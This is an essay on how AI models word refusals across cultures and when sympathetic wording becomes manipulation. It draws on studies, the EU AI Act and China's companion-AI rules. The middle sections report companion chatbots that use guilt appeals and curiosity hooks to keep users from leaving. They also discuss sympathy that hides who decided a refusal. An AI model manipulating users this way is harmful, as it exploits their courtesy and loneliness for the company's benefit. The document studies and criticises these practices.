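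A model could also mistake a second request for an attempt to wear it down, and it might then become colder or start to lecture. It would be rebuking someone who thought they were being polite. A safer second reply would calmly state that the answer won't change, then offer whatever help is available. This is blunter than many people would be with an acquaintance, but it doesn't accuse the user of anything.

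There are good reasons not to make too much of this. Most ritual refusals concern offers and invitations, and people who grew up with them know when they apply. An Iranian customer, for example, doesn't expect a bank's computer to decline a payment out of politeness. People everywhere also repeat and rephrase requests to AI models because it often works, so a second request is very weak evidence of the person's culture.

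## When does a sympathetic refusal become manipulation?

A developer who adds sympathy to a refusal usually hopes that the user will stay calm, accept other help and stop asking. Since the sympathy is meant to change what the user does, it matters how it does so. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works neither by force nor by giving someone good reasons. Philosophers disagree about exactly what makes it wrong, so a case that hardly anyone would defend is a useful starting point.

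### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most of them earn more when people keep chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user leaves. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user there, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

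The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a similar chatbot for 15 minutes and send a farewell. Each person got one of six replies and could leave immediately.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
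| A complaint that the user is leaving without answering | 1.46 | 55 |
| The chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |

The guilt appeal in the second row quadrupled the number of messages, and the curiosity hook in the last row increased it much more, by up to 14 times in the paper's summary. Neither people's reported guilt nor their enjoyment explained any of these effects. Anger explained some of the extra messages, as people told the chatbot off, and curiosity explained much of the hook's effect.

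Politeness also kept people talking. In 250 of the conversations that continued, the researchers found that 43% of participants replied courteously, although 75% repeated that they were leaving. After the guilt appeal, the courteous share was 54%. One participant assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges. The guilt appeal made them more inclined to give up the app (70 against 46 on a 100-point scale), but the curiosity hook did not (43), even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. The curiosity hook, which held people longest, did no measurable damage to the company's goodwill, so a developer can't rely on complaints to reveal manipulation.

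### Three accounts and one refusal

The scripted sick-note refusal, which offers sympathy, an apology and help, is much milder. Whether it is manipulative depends partly on which account of manipulation is right.

On one account, manipulation changes what people do by bypassing their reason. A sympathetic refusal mostly passes this test, because the user can see that the answer is no and can judge the offer of help. The sympathetic sentence may still calm the user without informing them, but a receptionist's pleasant voice does the same, and few people would call that manipulative. A sensible limit to add is that soothing words mustn't replace something the user needs in order to decide. "I understand how stressful this is" passes when a reason follows it, but is more doubtful when it takes the place of one.

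On another account, manipulation is wrong because it puts pressure on people. A manipulator leaves all options open but makes one unpleasant, as when a friend sulks until you cancel your other plans. The guilt appeal clearly applies this kind of pressure. The sick-note refusal applies very little, since the user can argue or close the window. It would apply more if the model wrote "I feel terrible about having to say no", because a considerate user might then feel they should comfort it.

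Manipulation can also involve exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness or a habit of courtesy. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe interfaces that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users serve the product's interests rather than their own. Under this definition, it matters who benefits. Sympathy that leads a user to write their employer an honest message helps the user. If a company kept the same wording because it reduced complaints, including justified ones, the company would benefit at the user's expense.

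The sick-note refusal is not objectionable under any of the accounts as it stands, but it would be worse under them if it gave no reason, displayed the model's own distress, or benefited only the company. Critics of scripted sympathy make three more specific complaints, any one of which can apply to a refusal without the others.

### Does the model feel sorry?

The first complaint is that "I'm sorry" expresses a feeling the model may not have. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz go further in *Chatbot apologies* and argue that a chatbot can't apologise at all. They place rote apologies, such as the recorded "We apologize for the delay" on a bank's phone line, at one extreme and categorical apologies, the philosopher Nick Smith's term for the weightiest kind, at the other. A categorical apology has twelve typical features, including accepting responsibility, promising not to do it again, and feeling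 sorrow or guilt.

A chatbot's apology obviously isn't categorical, but then few human apologies are. The case for the stronger conclusion has three main steps:

1. Apologising is an act, like an umpire's call, and it takes a speaker with the right standing. Even a chatbot that could state facts might be unable to apologise.
2. An apology expresses an attitude towards oneself. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of the word, and repeating other people's "I" doesn't give it beliefs about itself.
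3. Pretending doesn't help. If a user treats a chatbot's statement about train times as a real assertion, the pretence is useful because it tells them something about trains. Pretending that the chatbot has apologised tells them only about an imaginary chatbot.

The second step depends on a disputed view of language models. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think these models probably have something at least a little like beliefs. The third step is also weaker for refusals than for mistakes. A user who reads "I'm sorry, I can't open this link" may learn that the fault lies with the software and not with them, which is a useful fact about the world.

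In a refusal, "I'm sorry" often expresses regret rather than an apology. A doctor who says "I'm sorry, I can't prescribe that" is expressing regret about the patient's disappointment, not accepting blame or promising to prescribe it next time. It is uncertain whether a model has any regret to express, but a developer can avoid the question by having the model say something like "That leaves you without a note for tomorrow," which acknowledges what the user has lost without attributing a feeling to anyone.

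### Does sympathy make it rude to object?

The second complaint is that a kind refusal could discourage people from challenging it when it is mistaken. Someone who receives an apology may feel obliged to accept it, and viewers of the roommate video expected the recipient to feel obliged to express forgiveness they didn't feel. Suppose a nurse asks which dose of a drug is dangerous, and a model refuses because it takes her for someone at risk. She has good reason to object, but if people respond to AI models in the same way, the sympathetic wording may make her feel rude for insisting, and she may go without the answer.

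The courteous replies to the clinging chatbot show that people can feel obliged to be polite to software. Kind wording may also reduce people's sense of freedom. In their 2026 workshop paper *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci cite an experiment with a vaccination chatbot that used empathetic phrases meant to support people's autonomy. When the chatbot often failed to answer questions, the phrases made people feel less autonomous.

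This doesn't establish that sympathy stops users from objecting to a refusal. A curt "No" might deter them just as much, and Li and colleagues predicted that some kinds of concern would provoke users into arguing. Either way, a model can reduce the risk by inviting correction, for example with "If you're asking as a clinician, tell me what you need it for."

### Who decided?

The third complaint is that sympathy can hide who made the decision and why. Branch and Covaci instructed one GPT-5.2 assistant to be warm and another to be neutral and procedural, then gave both the same message from someone whose application had failed for unclear reasons. The warm assistant began, "I'm sorry you're dealing with that". They argue that if the office that rejected the application used this chatbot, it would seem to be on the applicant's side while acting for the office.

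The researchers didn't test their interpretation on users. The two replies also differed in substance. The neutral assistant offered to find the deadline and the evidence cited in the rejection notice, and to help request an explanation if the notice gave none. The warm one offered to identify the reason and the next step but didn't mention a deadline. For an applicant who might miss the chance to appeal, that omission matters more than the tone. The instruction to be warm may have caused the omission, but one pair of replies isn't enough to establish that.

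An AI model that refuses on principle turns the user down and commiserates in the same reply. The fault in "I wish I could help, but my guidelines don't allow it" is that it presents the guidelines as separate from the model's own wishes, although the company behind the guidelines also trained the model.

Some users feel manipulated by a chatbot's sympathy. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. One felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to his irritation instead of the problem he had raised. He said, "It glosses over errors or a refusal to respond." Another felt that a chatbot's empathy after it failed at a task was an attempt to manipulate her "a little", and that it made her less open. Only a few interviewees described this reaction, but they were objecting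 to sympathy used in place of an answer, which developers can correct.

### The defence from ordinary politeness

People who receive a letter beginning "Dear Sir" don't conclude that the sender is fond of them. If users also read a model's "I'm sorry" as a polite convention, it doesn't deceive them.

The interviews support this defence. At least three-quarters of the participants described AI empathy as a programmed imitation. Most thought that a chatbot could understand them, express support and help, but couldn't care or share their feelings. One said that users "kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because it is comforting. All 21 participants had used chatbots for therapy or companionship, and the researchers had selected only people who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Their scepticism is notable because one might expect people with this experience to be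 taken in.

However, almost all of them reported telling chatbots more when they perceived empathy, including details of grief and trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy. One thought an empathetic chatbot could lead people to reveal identifying information "without even knowing it". A few assumed that developers of empathetic chatbots would protect their data better, though a kind tone isn't evidence of that.

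So knowing that the sympathy is simulated doesn't stop it from having an effect, but the effect may not be bad. One man said he could share more with ChatGPT because it was a computer program and he wouldn't feel embarrassed. People who want to talk about a death may be glad that something made it easier. The interviews also rely on memory and have no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the participants would have disclosed to a colder chatbot.

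Sympathetic wording that leads users to disclose more is harder to justify in a refusal. "I understand how stressful this is" may prompt a user who is ill to describe their illness in the hope of changing the answer. If no explanation could change it, they have given up private information for nothing. Asking how many days they missed is easier to justify, because the answer helps the assistant find another solution.

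### Ritual and sincerity

The defence should work better where people understand courtesy as ritual. A guest who declines dinner in China, or a taxi driver in Iran who waves away the fare, isn't lying, because everyone knows the custom. Japanese students were also less inclined than Americans to treat an apology as an admission of guilt. A user with these expectations may find it odd to ask whether a model is really sorry.

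But treating sympathy as a ritual addresses only the complaint about feelings. It may strengthen the complaint that sympathy makes it harder to object, because a ritual includes an expected reply. If users are expected to accept an apology gracefully, those who know the custom have less room to say that the refusal was a mistake. A conventional phrase also doesn't identify who made the decision.

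A ritual also needs participants who have a recognized role in it. The taxi driver's offer shows respect because the driver could give up the fare, and the passenger can return the courtesy. An AI model has no fare to lose and no settled social rank, so people might regard its politeness as a harmless software convention or as a misuse of courtesies that belong between people.

Ritual and sincerity also don't belong to separate cultures. Confucius valued ritual highly but complained about people who performed it without reverence, and Americans sign business emails "best wishes" without thinking about it. The defence probably holds better for a formula that is conventional in the user's own language than for one translated from American customer service, though this is a prediction, not a finding.

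### What the rules prohibit

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the main clause into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
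2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Manipulation does not have to be intentional. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. A model can learn scripted empathy the same way. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

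The sick-note refusal almost certainly doesn't meet the third and fourth conditions. A harder case would be a chatbot that consoled people refused a disability benefit in a way that led many of them to miss the appeal deadline. They could suffer serious financial harm, and a separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The example in the guidelines is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with risks such as suicidal behaviour. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

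China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that customer service, question answering and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. The rules therefore cover a refusal from a virtual girlfriend but probably not one from an office assistant.

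China's rules bar providers of the services covered from using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights and interests, and from fostering emotional dependence. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the interaction promptly, which would rule out most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found. The rules also require some sympathy. When users show extreme emotions, providers must generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the rules apply to providers outside China.

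The companies' own principles set a lower threshold for manipulation than either law, because they don't require significant harm. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by psychological manipulation or concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. By that standard, it is questionable for a model to say it understands a user's stress when the user never mentioned any.

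The constitution also forbids white lies, but its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions. Whether a scripted "I'm sorry" breaks them therefore depends on whether it is a sincere assertion or a formula, and critics and defenders of politeness disagree about that. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how often the models comply.

### Would the phrase still work if the user knew why it was there?

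According to Anthropic's document, it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A developer can test for this by imagining an honest explanation beside each phrase of a refusal. The answers below are judgements, not experimental findings.

| Phrase | Honest explanation | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can help you write to your employer." | The user probably needs the employer to excuse the absence. | Yes |
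| "I'm sorry, but I can't write this." | People customarily soften a refusal. | Mostly, as a courtesy |
| "I understand how stressful this is." | Training has made the phrase common after this type of request. | Hardly, if the user never mentioned stress |
| "I wish I could help, but my guidelines don't allow it." | The wording directs annoyance away from the company that made the model. | No, and it may cause more annoyance |
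| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | The company earns more when people stay. | No |

Sympathetic wording "works" here if it has the effect the developer wants. An "I'm sorry" meant only to avoid sounding brusque can work even when everyone knows it is a convention, but one meant to stop the user from appealing would probably fail if the user were told its purpose.

The test can detect influence that depends on concealment, but it can miss influence that works even when people recognize it. Television viewers know why an episode ends on a cliffhanger and still want to see the next one, so "I want to say one more thing" might keep people in a chat even with the explanation attached. The interviewees who saw AI empathy as a simulation also kept confiding in the AI. The European Commission's guidelines cover techniques that people notice but can't resist.

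A phrase that passes the first check therefore needs a second one, to see whether users who know why it is there would want the developer to keep it. A developer can test this by explaining the phrase's purpose to half of a group of real users, then comparing how many in each half accept the alternative help offered, dispute the refusal, or would prefer it without the phrase.

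## Can one refusal style serve users everywhere?

One policy on what to refuse can serve users everywhere, but the wording probably has to vary. Japanese speakers tend to apologise more than Americans when they refuse, Danish call-centre agents dropped phrases that Scottish agents kept, and a casual, humanlike chatbot may gain trust in Brazil and lose it in Japan. A developer therefore must decide which parts of a refusal can vary between users, and whether the company, the model or the user chooses the changes.

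### What should stay the same

The decision, the reason and the help on offer should be the same for everyone. If an assistant refuses to forge a sick note in English but writes one in Korean, its policy has changed as well as its wording. The assistant has to give its reason so that users can correct a misunderstanding or ask for something else. Giving the real reason can conflict with local custom. Chinese speakers, for example, often refuse by citing a prior commitment, which an assistant would have to invent.

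The help should be equally useful everywhere, so its details may differ from country to country. Advice about self-certification, for example, is useless in a country that doesn't allow it.

Refusals can vary in directness, formality, apologies and the order of their parts, but they must be direct enough for users to tell that the assistant has refused.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), localisation can't override any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI's February statement, adds that localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to omit something, it should tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why.

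The policy allows a different tone but does not specify which tone suits which users. The pilot OpenAI describes, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, concerns local curricula and teaching methods.

### The sick note in four designs

The table shows how the sick-note refusal might look under four designs. The Japanese replies are in translation.

| Design | English-speaking user | Japanese-speaking user |
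|---|---|---|
| One plain style for all | "I can't write a note in a doctor's name, because no doctor has made that statement. I can help you write to your employer." | The same sentences, in ordinary polite Japanese |
| A style for each language | "I'm sorry, but I can't write a note in a doctor's name, because no doctor has made that statement. I can help you write to your employer." | "I am very sorry. As no doctor has made that statement, I am unable to prepare a note in a doctor's name. Please let me help you write to your employer." |
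| A style inferred from the user's writing | To someone who typed "need dr note asap": "Can't do a note in a doctor's name, since no doctor has said that. I can help you message your boss now." | To someone who wrote casually: the same content, in casual verb forms |
| A tone the user sets | After choosing "brief": "I can't write this in a doctor's name, as no doctor has said it. I can draft a message to your employer." | After choosing "warm": "I'm sorry this leaves you without a note. I can't write one in a doctor's name, because no doctor has made that statement. Let's write to your employer together." |

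All eight replies contain the same refusal, reason and offer. The formal Japanese reply gives the reason before the refusal, which is easy in Japanese because the verb and its negation come at the end of the sentence. The examples only illustrate the designs, and a developer would need native speakers to write the actual replies.

### One plain style for all

A plain style gives everyone the same information, and nobody has to guess a user's culture. It is the easiest design to check, since a reviewer can compare the refusal in each language with one reference text. It also contains little that could seem manipulative, and regular users soon learn to recognise it.

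The main drawback of using a single refusal style everywhere is that it may seem plain to the people who designed it but curt or odd to others. Developers learn what people like partly from conversations and ratings, which come disproportionately from people who write in English. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compares the languages of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M with those of internet users worldwide. In that sample, 76.3% of the conversations were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese made up 1.8% of the conversations but 19.4% of users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. Companies have far more data of their own, which may be less skewed towards English.

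A plain style can't be identical in every language. In Japanese, even a sentence like Matsumoto's "today is Saturday" needs a verb form that fits the relationship between speaker and listener. A refusal does too, so somebody has to choose the form.

### A style for each language or country

A developer could instead let native speakers decide what sounds normal in their language. The best evidence for doing so comes from translated work emails. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five emails into Japanese. In each, an American employee wrote to a supervisor to ask for more time, decline an after-hours event, disagree about a timeline, apologise for incorrect data, or say thank you. The model translated every email under three different prompts:

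1. The first only asked for a translation.
2. The second explained that a US employee was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite, natural tone.
3. The third added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as how to use titles, honorifics and humble phrases.

Under the first prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added a suffix such as *-san*. It used surnames under the second prompt and surnames with job titles under the third. Words that intensify an apology or thanks appeared 7 times across the five emails under the first prompt and 12 times under each of the others.

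Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all fifteen translations, in random order, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply with the email |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Reader described | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette rules added | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Translations from both longer prompts scored significantly higher on tone than those from the first prompt, and did not differ significantly from each other. Only the prompt with etiquette rules significantly increased willingness to comply. Most of the gain in tone therefore came from telling the model who would read the email. The total gain in tone was less than a third of a point, and readers already rated the simple translations well.

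Although the etiquette rules included the advice that Japanese speakers avoid direct refusals, the adapted emails were about as direct as the originals. The adaptation mainly changed the forms of address and the level of humility, and made apologies or thanks stronger. If those changes produced the higher ratings, an assistant could make a refusal sound more appropriate in Japanese without making it vaguer.

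The evidence for refusals is still thin, because only one of the five emails was a refusal and the ratings combine all five. An employee declining a supervisor's invitation also has a clear rank, which an AI assistant lacks. Since the readers saw no emails by Japanese writers, the results don't show how close even the best translation came to what Japanese writers normally write.

### Why language is a poor guide to culture

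A developer who writes one refusal style per language has to choose whose habits to follow. Félix-Brasdefer found, for example, that Mexican and Dominican students refuse differently in Spanish. Setting the style by country would separate those two groups, but people from different regions of one country also differ in how they refuse and what they consider polite, according to Indiana University's teaching page *Pragmatic Variation*.

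English is an even worse guide to a user's culture because so many people use it as a second language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares the share of AI users in each country who mostly write in English with the share of the population that knows English. The share of AI users is disproportionately high in Africa, Asia and Oceania, while in Europe and the Americas it is generally lower than the share of people who know English. The estimates are noisy, and early users may have been unusually well educated. Even so, a refusal style that suits Americans would reach many people who learned English at school and whose norms for refusing come from another culture.

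Bilingual users' preferences are also hard to predict. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026), 25 Korean speakers with English as their second language chose replies to suit imaginary users. 81% of the chosen replies met the researchers' criterion for a good match when the user knew little English, but only 61% did when the user's English was at a native level. Fluent users may be the hardest to design for because they can manage with several kinds of reply.

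### Does a cultural persona help?

Instead of writing a style for each culture, a developer could give the model a persona, such as a native speaker of Korean. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this works as well as having the model write in Korean. They gave eight models 600 internet forum questions about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and relatives. For each of twelve languages, the models answered once in that language and once in English as a "native speaker" of it. The researchers translated the answers in other languages into English to compare the two sets.

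The persona answers contained more words associated with friendliness and a positive tone. But GPT-4o, the judge, rated them less formal, less concrete and less attentive to people's feelings and relationships. When the models had to choose one course of action, the persona made them more likely to recommend confrontation.

One user had a boyfriend who always answered criticism with "I didn't mean to". Writing in Korean, GPT-5.5 drafted a message to him that expressed hope he wouldn't hear the feedback as an attack. Writing in English as a "native Korean speaker", it drafted one that told him to take responsibility. The results show that a persona can add warm words while making the advice less considerate. Won and Hu point out that they didn't compare either kind of answer with advice from real speakers, so it's unclear which is more Korean.

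*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) did have human answers for comparison. In the human study, 598 people rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that set a person apart, such as pride, than to those that connect people, such as friendliness, while Latin Americans did the reverse. When six models answered as members of these groups, all six wrongly favoured the connecting emotions when answering as European Americans, even though that group is very well documented.

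The personas' answers were also too uniform. The researchers measured variety as an effective number of answers:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at point i of a six-point scale, so N is 6 if people use every point equally and 1 if they all choose the same one. N averaged 4.94 for the Americans and 2.79 for the models' American persona. An assistant with such a persona would treat people from a country as much more alike than they are.

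The Mexican and Chilean personas matched people better with English prompts than with Spanish ones, but English doesn't always work better. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally specific tasks in 14 languages, translating the prompts into English lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. Persian prompts also improved GPT-4o's grasp of *taarof*. Developers therefore have to test which language works better for each task.

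Some of the benefit of personas may be unrelated to culture. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that personas raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria by 10.4 points on average. The best persona was a professor, so the instruction may have just made the model answer more carefully.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, examined what happens to individuals when a model knows their group. They had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, on behalf of 1,000 people who had taken it. Giving the models a profile, with details such as age, education and continent, made their answers match people's real ones better in five of the seven models. But the answers also moved towards those typical of each person's group. The researchers counted how often this was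 true:

distance(model's answers, group's typical answers) < distance(person's own answers, group's typical answers)

Another randomly chosen member of the group would meet this condition about 50% of the time. GPT-5.1 met it 81% of the time, but the correlation between its answers and the real ones rose only from 0.58 to 0.61.

Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but some of it is unavoidable. If you know only someone's age, education and continent, the typical answer for that group is a sensible guess. It becomes a problem when a model treats the guess as fact, for example by apologising profusely to a blunt user because the user lives in Osaka.

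### A style inferred from how the user writes

A model could ignore nationality and adapt to how each person writes. Someone who types a hurried question in lower case probably doesn't want three formal sentences of regret, wherever they are from. Users don't need to choose a setting, and the model can adjust as the conversation develops.

Models already do some of this without special instructions. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. She measured how much each side echoed the other's wording:

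echoing = P(reply has a feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

In English, ChatGPT scored 0.068 for echoing its users' common function words, such as pronouns and prepositions. Its users scored 0.035, which is about how much people echo each other. ChatGPT also echoed more than its users in the other seven languages. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently.

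Copying a user's style isn't always welcome, however. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English answered difficult questions about short videos with suggestions from two AI models, one using standard American English and the other African American English. They relied more on the standard model, trusted it more and preferred it. Another 487 participants, who used queer slang, also relied more on the standard model but had no clear preference, and they felt more social presence from the model that used their slang. Users could react even worse to a refusal in a borrowed dialect, because they might think the model was mocking them.

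Copying the user's tone also fails where one side is expected to be more polite than the other. A Japanese customer may write casually to a company and still expect a polite reply, so the casual reply in the table would probably be a mistake.

The model may also misjudge who the user is. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small open models with simulated conversations. The models inferred users' gender and race from stereotyped hobbies and foods, and all three sometimes assumed a gender that contradicted what the user had told them. In one example, a model assumed a man was a woman because he discussed clothing design. The researchers could correct this by adjusting the model's internal representation of the user, but users can't do that and may not know that the model has guessed anything.

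Conversation history may be a better basis for tailoring responses than a demographic profile, though it isn't clearly more accurate. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a past conversation about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's rate of moving towards the group average fell from 81% to 32%. But its answers matched people's real ones slightly less well than when it was given no information about them.

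A user who dislikes a model's tone may keep writing in the same way, so their messages may not show that the tone is wrong. In *Mind the Style* (2026), a chatbot's style had little effect on how people wrote to it during a short navigation task, although style may still influence how people judge the communication.

### A tone the user sets

If users choose the tone, the model doesn't have to infer their preference, and two people from the same city can get different refusals. ChatGPT already combines a default style with user settings. In its announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI describes the default as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says users can adjust its warmth and enthusiasm.

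Many users will probably never open the tone settings, so the company still has to choose a good default. Those who do will likely be thinking about everyday chat, and someone who picks "warm" to get friendlier recipes may not want extra sympathy with a refusal. One user may also take "warm" to mean an apology, while another takes it to mean quick practical help. A settings page could avoid this by showing two sample refusals and asking which the user prefers.

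The best choice seems to be a polite default for each language, written by native speakers, that users could make briefer or warmer. The decision, reason and help would be the same everywhere. The model could still infer simple things, such as that a hurried user wants a short reply, without guessing the user's background.

### Objections to varying the style

Apologising by default in Japanese stereotypes Japanese speakers as wanting apologies. Stereotyping can be worse when a model acts out an identity. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports frequent stereotyping of Hispanic, Middle Eastern and nonbinary personas. A developer can reduce stereotyping by adapting only wording conventions, such as verb forms and where an apology goes, and never assuming what a user believes or feels. Any default, even a plain one, will still suit some people badly, so users need an easy way to change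 it.

Users could mistake a gentle refusal for an invitation to negotiate. Tenzer and colleagues describe a similar workplace misunderstanding, in which a Japanese employee says "It is possible" to signal doubt and an American colleague takes it as a yes. An assistant should soften the words around the refusal but keep the refusal itself clear. In Japanese, it can apologise, use honorifics and still end with *dekimasen*, the ordinary polite word for "cannot".

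The formal Japanese reply in the table might end with *itashikanemasu*, a customer-service phrase that means "am unable to do". Native speakers know this, but somebody still learning Japanese could read it as a yes because it has no negative ending. English speakers would then get clearer refusals than some users of the Japanese version. A developer can require that users in every language understand the refusal about equally well, and reject any style that fails this test, however polite it sounds. Making every language equally blunt wouldn't be enough, because a literal translation can also be confusing.

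With three settings each for directness, formality, apology and order, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible refusal styles, or 1,620 across 20 languages, which is too many to test with native speakers. Tenzer and colleagues needed about 50 hours to analyse 20 emails. A default and one brief alternative in each language would make only 40 versions. A developer with less money could start with the plain style in every language and adapt it first where native speakers report problems. Speakers of smaller languages would probably wait longest, which is unfair, and this plan doesn't solve that.

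### Testing a style over several turns

Tenzer and colleagues' method is a good starting point. A Japanese speaker and an outside specialist analysed the emails together, and native speakers rated different versions without seeing the English originals. For an assistant's refusals, a developer would need to add conversation, because a phrase that works once may irritate people the third time. The test could go as follows:

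1. Native speakers from several regions write the refusal as they would expect it from a good service, without seeing the English version. Their texts show what is normal and provide a comparison for the model's.
2. Two bilingual reviewers separately write down what each version refuses, why, and what help it offers. The developer fixes any difference between languages before testing the tone.
3. Other native speakers receive a realistic task, such as dealing with an employer who wants a sick note, and a bonus for finding an honest solution. The computer assigns them at random to the plain or the adapted style. They write their own messages for at least four turns and can ask again, object or leave.
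4. In some conversations, the assistant refuses a legitimate request by mistake. This shows whether polite wording discourages people from objecting.
5. Afterwards, participants explain in their own words whether the assistant would write the note if they asked again, why it refused, and what they can do next. Only then do they rate the tone.
6. Trained reviewers read the conversations for problems that the participants missed.

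The group should also include second-language speakers. Participants shouldn't answer questions after every turn, because asking whether the assistant refused would make them look for a refusal.

Trained reviewers are necessary because ordinary users can overlook serious faults in a pleasant reply. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) examined emotional support from AI models. Experts identified replies that endorsed the user's view of a situation, and a majority of ordinary raters noticed the endorsement in only 60% of them. The ordinary raters also gave broadly similar helpfulness ratings to a friend-like persona and a therapist-like one, although the friend-like persona endorsed users more.

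The developer should decide in advance what counts as failure. For example, it could require that 95% of people understand that the answer is no. To measure a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number of people needed for each style in each language is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.95 and m = 0.03, the required sample is about 203 people. Comparing the plain and adapted styles in one language would take about 406, and testing second-language users separately would double that.

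Companies change their models' tone often, so results from one round of testing will go out of date. After each update, reviewers could repeat the second step on a sample of refusals in every language. They would need to repeat the conversations with native speakers only in languages where the wording has changed noticeably.
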